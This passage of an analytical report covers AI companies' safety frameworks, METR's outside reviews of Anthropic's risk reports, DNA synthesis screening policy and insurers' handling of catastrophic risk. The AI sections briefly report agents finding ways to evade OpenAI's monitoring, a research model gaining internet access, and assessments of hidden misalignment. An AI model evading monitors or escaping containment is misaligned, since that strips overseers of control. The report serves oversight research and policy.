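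Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. At double the rate, they would fit two such years into one and multiply effective scale by 81.

METR's original proposal relied on concrete tests, but Anthropic now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. Staff have to make a judgement, the company's executives decide whether to accept it, and nobody outside the company can veto their decision.

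The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal its models, that no employee, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models do not have dangerous goals. Anthropic commits to delaying its own work until it can make such an argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

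### How the frameworks changed

Companies have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. Most of the Anthropic entries below come from the company's public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
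| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation and extends safety reviews to some internal uses | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do, and adds risk reports and public safety goals | Both |
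| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| November 2026 | OpenAI describes new safety cases and reviews before a model moves to wider use | Tighter |

The most important rewrite of Anthropic's policy came in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is the free-rider problem again, but among companies. However, Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competition.

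METR foresaw this difficulty in 2023. It thought a company might continue development if rivals' work was dangerous enough and the company had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe. Anthropic makes a milder commitment in its current policy. It promises to acknowledge in its risk reports when its models pose significant risks, and to describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

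*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously accepts the change. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would break. It also thinks the new reports make Anthropic's work more transparent, although they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

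Anthropic departed slightly even from its earlier rules when they were inconvenient. After the rules' first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from its tests. It thought the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for reporting them. However, it responded to the missed deadline partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

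### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic did a trial run of its new reports in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. They published reviews by an internal team and by METR. METR liked the process but warned that it would not catch a developer trying to game the review.

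Later reviews were more critical. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Because the objection came before the planned changes, this is good evidence that outside researchers affected at least the report's text.

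Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's defences would probably stop much of the harm if some of its models were misaligned. If one of these claims is wrong, the others should still hold. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the section includes that review.

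In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the models in use in July was low. This was their best guess, and they based it chiefly on the models' limited capabilities. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

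A company that argues a model is safe because it is not capable enough to be dangerous has to make that argument again for every new model, and one day it will fail. The company would then have to rely on its alignment training and monitoring, which the reviewers found to be the weakest parts of its overall safety argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and its comments did not change the conclusions.

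Some critics think METR cannot do this job at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to a September essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them, and that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR discloses these ties and says that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit.

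The objection about authority is stronger than the one about friendship. METR has repeatedly published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, so its ties do not seem to have silenced it. But it depends on companies for information. To assess one model's research abilities before release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but AI companies give METR free access to their models, which it needs for its research.

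Unlike a bank supervisor, METR cannot stay when an AI company wants it to leave, so its access is likely to be least secure when its findings are worst for the company.

### The threshold for accelerated research

In November METR published a much deeper investigation. Anthropic gave it forecasts for a future model and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup.

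This is close to the definition of "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy, but the estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, so METR's range would mean multiplying it by between about 17 (9^1.3) and 729 (9^3). The low end would be well short of the threshold and the high end far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

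On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. But METR thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration in August, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It did so in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the statement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

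The timing suggests that METR's work may have prompted the announcement, but both could have followed from the same internal data. Anthropic saw the assessment before publication because it had the right to redact it. A draft of the amendment written before METR shared its conclusions would help settle this.

The wording may also affect whether Anthropic must obtain outside reviews of its risk reports. The company must obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted report if it covers a "highly capable" model, one that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. If the threshold has been met only because of models that do not exist yet, the company could argue that no current model is highly capable. Until the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, and that review can be private.

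Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could make the danger worse, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered to its conclusions. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

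### Pauses and delays

Under the 2023 proposal, a company might one day have to stop, and in 2026 two companies did so briefly. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

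*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case requires the developer to show that a system is safe enough, whereas under the early frameworks a company could continue until a test showed danger. But a developer can still approve its own weak case, and METR's criticisms of Anthropic's long risk report show that even a detailed argument can fall short.

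An incident caused the September pause, and no framework threshold seems to have triggered it. Researchers had more influence on the remedy, because they had been arguing for containment tests and safety cases before OpenAI needed them.

Anthropic's delay, by contrast, did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

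The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). It estimated that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. The low figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies continue in the meantime.

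The estimate comes from a model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number deserves little confidence. It also measures only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security, the delay could be worth much more than three days. The company could show this by publishing what it fixed and having METR confirm the fix before pretraining begins.

### Whether companies use research more deeply than governments

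Companies have reached all five levels of uptake. Their executives discuss extinction in public, their staff assess it at length, and their frameworks contain commitments. They also employ safety researchers, give evaluators access to their models, and sometimes change what they do. Replying to a critic, Amodei said that worrying results from trials of how much Anthropic's models could help with biology were one reason for its strong safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that such choices cost the company a substantial amount.

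The clearest change in practice came from a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for ways the company's AI agents could avoid its monitoring. They found several, and they also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. By October the company was monitoring every such run for its most capable models. Attacks by its agents that summer had given it another reason to do so.

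Unlike most academics, in-house researchers can study a model before the public knows it exists and take their results directly to the people who decide on its release. They also depend on the company for their salaries, their data and permission to publish. Outsiders therefore learn about the findings the company chooses to disclose, and have little idea how many warnings its executives read and disregard.

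Companies are also spending far more on the AI development that creates the danger. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its chip design team, and its heavy use of computing to speed up its own AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before his September call to slow down. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, a strategy he calls the "race to the top".

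OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in adopting frameworks, which gives this strategy some support. But companies can also copy a weaker standard, as GovAI's worry about the 2026 rewrite illustrates. Another problem is that the strategy gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with its rivals whatever its researchers find. The strategy would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it give up its place at the frontier.

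### What could hold a company to its policy

A board could insist that executives follow a framework. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports on an unusual board arrangement described in Anthropic's securities filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to move faster or to be more careful. The trust could replace directors who ignored the framework, although the rules that give it this power can be amended.

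Investors have shown little sign of wanting more caution. On 10 November, Anthropic told them that it had met its threshold. Investors who compared the filing with the policy would have learned that, by the company's own account, several catastrophic threats might now develop very quickly. Nine days later, Anthropic launched the largest initial public offering in history, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before the offering, the center had published a statement criticising the risks that Anthropic takes. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

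Companies list dangers in securities filings partly to protect themselves, because shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company knew about and hid. This makes the statement about the threshold more credible than a blog post would be, since a false one could cost the company money. But a warning to investors is not a commitment to safety. Disclosure law requires only that companies tell investors about the danger, and it does not protect people who own no shares but would suffer in a catastrophe.

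AI safety laws make companies follow the frameworks they publish, but California's largest fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised. Anthropic also keeps a separate "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes. Calvin complains that this document is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. If regulators can enforce only the compliance document, Anthropic could violate its better-known policy without breaking the law.

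Anthropic promises to show the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, to let them report violations anonymously, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Jacob Coxon's resignation showed how much attention one employee can attract. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in the days that followed. Employees have this influence partly because a company that loses its best researchers falls behind. But one of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold is to build models that can replace all its researchers and engineers. A company with such models could lose the people most likely to object without falling behind.

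## DNA suppliers and insurers

Companies that make DNA to order began checking their customers and orders long before any AI company published a frontier safety framework. Insurers have studied disasters for even longer. Both industries deal with catastrophic risk as part of their ordinary business, and in both, a company's precautions mostly benefit other people.

### Why DNA suppliers check orders

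A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Laboratories use this service to develop vaccines, tests and drugs, but it could also provide some of the material for a biological weapon. In 2002 scientists in New York State made working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, and one of them said they did it to warn about terrorism.

Suppliers that screen orders verify who the customer is and use software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order, and the supplier may refuse it, report it to the authorities or ask the customer to explain it.

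Companies had practical reasons to start screening orders, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. A 2004 US law set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for making smallpox virus without permission, and suppliers feared unknowingly helping a customer break it. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, which embarrassed the industry. Suppliers also expected regulation and wanted to influence it before anything went wrong. A company could act on all these motives without giving any weight to the deaths a pandemic would cause.

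### The industry's own rules

Suppliers nearly settled on a weaker standard in 2009. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest, proposed a fully automatic check that would be faster and cheaper than one with expert review. A group of German companies was already drafting a code that required experts, and *Nature* described a "standards war". Critics pointed out that many companies already screened more thoroughly than the proposal required, and its supporters withdrew it within months. That November the same two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol requires human review of suspicious matches. These companies changed their practice a year before the US government published its first guidance, which was voluntary.

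The trade magazine GEN reported in 2009 that the consortium's five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the same share for the consortium's later members and infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. Both the share and the inference are uncertain. The market has changed greatly since 2009, a company's share of sales can differ from its share of orders, and some suppliers outside the consortium may also screen.

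Screening has come to make up a larger share of the cost of a DNA order as DNA has become cheaper, because experts' salaries have not fallen with it. Suppose one order in 20 needs an hour of an expert's time, at $60. That adds an average of $3 to each order, which is 0.3% of the price of a $1,000 order but 5% of a $60 one. A rival that skips the check can charge less. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House acknowledges in its 2026 policy that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

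### The researchers behind the rules

Researchers proposed most of the main ideas early. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church suggested screening every order for DNA and licensing the machines that make it. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended allowing researchers to spend federal money only with suppliers that screen. In 2007 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, and two partners examined the policy options with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. In 2015 the institute returned to the idea of restricting federal money, noting that federally funded scientists were a very large share of American customers and that suppliers would want to keep them.

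Researchers also made screening cheaper. In 2019 the MIT Media Lab launched SecureDNA, free software that compares orders in encrypted form, so a supplier's customers do not have to reveal their designs. NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a shared international tool in 2020. Their proposal led to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which gives away open-source screening software. Tessa Alexanian, who helped to build that software and advised on several policies, now runs the DNA security programme at Sentinel Bio, an American non-profit. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel Bio aims to have more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. This is harder than covering 80% of the market, because a tiny supplier counts as much as a large one.

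The funding rule is good evidence of influence because a specific recommendation from 2006 became federal policy in 2024. But the 18-year delay suggests that research alone was not enough. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. They attribute the increase to COVID-19, fears about AI and national security, and the industry's unusual support for regulation. Most of the 18 later actions were bills, letters and reports, so the count is a better measure of attention than of changed practice.

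### From guidance to a condition of funding

The US health department's 2010 guidance on screening DNA orders was voluntary, and so was the broader version it issued in 2023. The first penalty for suppliers that didn't follow such guidance came through AI policy. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. The resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) describes itself as a way to manage the risks of AI. Scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared they were following it, so other suppliers would lose those customers.

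This condition was due to start on 26 April 2025. President Trump had already cancelled the AI order in January, and on 5 May he told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was due that August, but the White House published it 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. It will apply in full from October 2027, and it works like this:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards for screening, then tests and verifies the organisations that do it.
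2. A supplier sends its orders to a verified screener, confirms who its customers are, reports suspicious orders and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. The health department publishes a list of suppliers that meet the requirements, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.
4. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers on the list.
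5. Those who break the rule can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The biggest improvement is the independent testing, because under the 2024 framework suppliers attested to their own compliance. But NIST will do the work only if it has the money. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, said it was uncertain whether NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the same reporter that screening was necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

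The policy does not cover companies and laboratories without federal funding, and only Congress can close that gap. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in a letter calling for a law requiring screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted it to the White House science office. The letter probably did not cause the November policy, which was already overdue. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in January 2026, and a House bill followed in August, but Congress has not passed the law the signatories requested.

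The signatories had different interests. Suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that made their rivals pay for screening too. AI companies would bear almost none of the cost, and screening could stop some of the harm if their own safeguards failed. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could also favour large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily. The free software reduces this danger.

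### Rules outside the United States

| Country or body | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Screening guidance (October 2024) | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act (proposed December 2025) | Would bind all sellers, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would require screening, but has stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |
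| International Organization for Standardization | ISO 20688 standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

Britain's biosecurity strategy provided large sums for laboratories, but its screening guidance is less binding than America's, and suppliers that ignore it face no penalty. The guidance asks suppliers to verify every customer, and asks both suppliers and customers to keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years.

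American rules also affect foreign suppliers that want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that a rule covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The November policy will affect fewer orders because it excludes purchases made without federal funding. China has no national guidance on screening, although some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the consortium.

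### Why insurers study catastrophes

Insurers need research on disasters to set their prices, and they need it even more to decide how much money to keep in reserve. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down this year. If the fires are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely get more than 130. If the danger is instead a single flood with a 1% chance of destroying all 10,000 houses, the expected number of claims is still 100, but the insurer will get either none or 10,000. To be sure of paying, it would need about 77 times as much money as it would for 130 fire claims.

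Regulators make insurers prepare for losses that affect many policies at once. European Union rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Lloyd's of London, a market in which many groups of investors insure large risks, requires the firms that manage those groups to test how each group would fare in a set of disaster scenarios.

Lloyd's also pays for research on larger shocks. In October 2023 it published the first of nine "systemic risk" scenarios, which it produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a business school group separate from CSER. In this scenario, extreme weather ruins harvests in several major farming regions and causes shortages of food and water around the world. The researchers estimated how much the shortages would reduce economic output over five years, compared with a forecast without the disaster. The weighted average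 across three levels of severity was a loss of $5 trillion.

Insurance Journal (2023) reported an expected loss of $711 billion, after allowing for the probability of such events. This implies a probability of about 14% over five years (711 ÷ 5,000), or 3% a year. The full $5 trillion loss is half of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe. But lost output is a poor measure of a famine's severity, because the people most likely to starve earn very little, and millions of them could die with only a small effect on the total.

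It is unclear whether the research has changed what insurers do. Lloyd's *Research methodology* describes it as general information that does not replace or inform the mandatory tests. Insurance would also cover only a small part of many such losses. In another scenario from the same series, a cyber attack on a payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) puts premiums for all cyber insurance in 2022 at about $9.2 billion, or about 0.26% of that loss.

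### Losses larger than an insurer's capital

An insurer's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but don't have to pay claims the company can't afford. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of capital and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of facing a disaster that brings $100 billion in claims. The expected claims are $100 million a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 million. Policyholders bear the rest unless a government covers it.

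Suppose the insurer could spend $5 million a year on precautions that would halve the claims to $50 billion. Expected claims would fall by $50 million a year, ten times the cost. But the disaster would still bankrupt the insurer, so the shareholders would lose the same $10 billion and gain nothing from the precautions. They would benefit only from measures that made the disaster less likely or brought the claims below $10 billion.

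Regulators could change this by requiring more capital, and customers may avoid an insurer that looks weak. But the 1-in-200 standard doesn't cover a 1-in-1,000 disaster, and few customers would check how their insurer would cope with one.

### What insurers refuse to cover

Excluding a disaster from its policies costs an insurer much less than preparing for it. British insurers agreed in the 1930s not to cover war damage on land, because bombing could destroy a whole city's insured buildings at once. Ordinary property policies still exclude war and nuclear accidents. When the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors, insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per accident. Congress added $500 million of public money in 1957 and capped the industry's liability at the total. Lloyd's told insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their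 cyber policies starting in 2023.

Insurers are now moving to exclude AI risks too. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. WR Berkley's applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, including one that removes cover for injury and property damage. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that more insurers were applying to use Verisk's exclusions by July (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

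The insurers seem worried mainly about lawsuits over mistakes by chatbots and other business tools, so the exclusions are weak evidence that they noticed research on human extinction. However, thousands of companies use the same few AI models, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them. Floods are hard to insure because they also cause many claims at once.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should reward customers who manage AI well instead of excluding AI from coverage. For ordinary losses, insurers could do this by charging careful companies less. This would work less well for catastrophes, because an insurer has little reason to reward a customer for preventing losses too large for the insurer to pay.

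An AI developer without insurance has to pay for the harm it causes, which should make it more careful. But limited liability caps its losses at what the company is worth, so a developer worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion than from one that costs $1 trillion.

### What makes a company act

DNA suppliers took precautions partly because a contract could not protect them if a terrorist used DNA they had sold. Prosecutors and newspapers would still look for the seller. An insurer, by contrast, can remove most of its exposure to a war by adding an exclusion to the policy, though this does nothing to prevent the war.

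Both industries also found ways to keep cautious firms from losing business to competitors. The DNA consortium gave its members a common standard of care, which can reduce the danger, although it could not bind other suppliers. Verisk's standard wording makes it easier for many insurers to drop the same risk. Customers may then struggle to find cover elsewhere, which can shift the cost of the risk to them without reducing it.

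Governments can use their money to change these incentives. The American government funds so much research that DNA suppliers will accept inspection to keep its grantees as customers. After the attacks of September 11, insurers began to exclude terrorism, so in 2002 Congress required them to offer terrorism cover and agreed to share the largest losses. A similar law for AI could give insurers a reason to inspect AI companies, because the insurers would have to pay the first part of any claim. It would help less in extreme cases, because after a global catastrophe the government might not be able to pay its share either.
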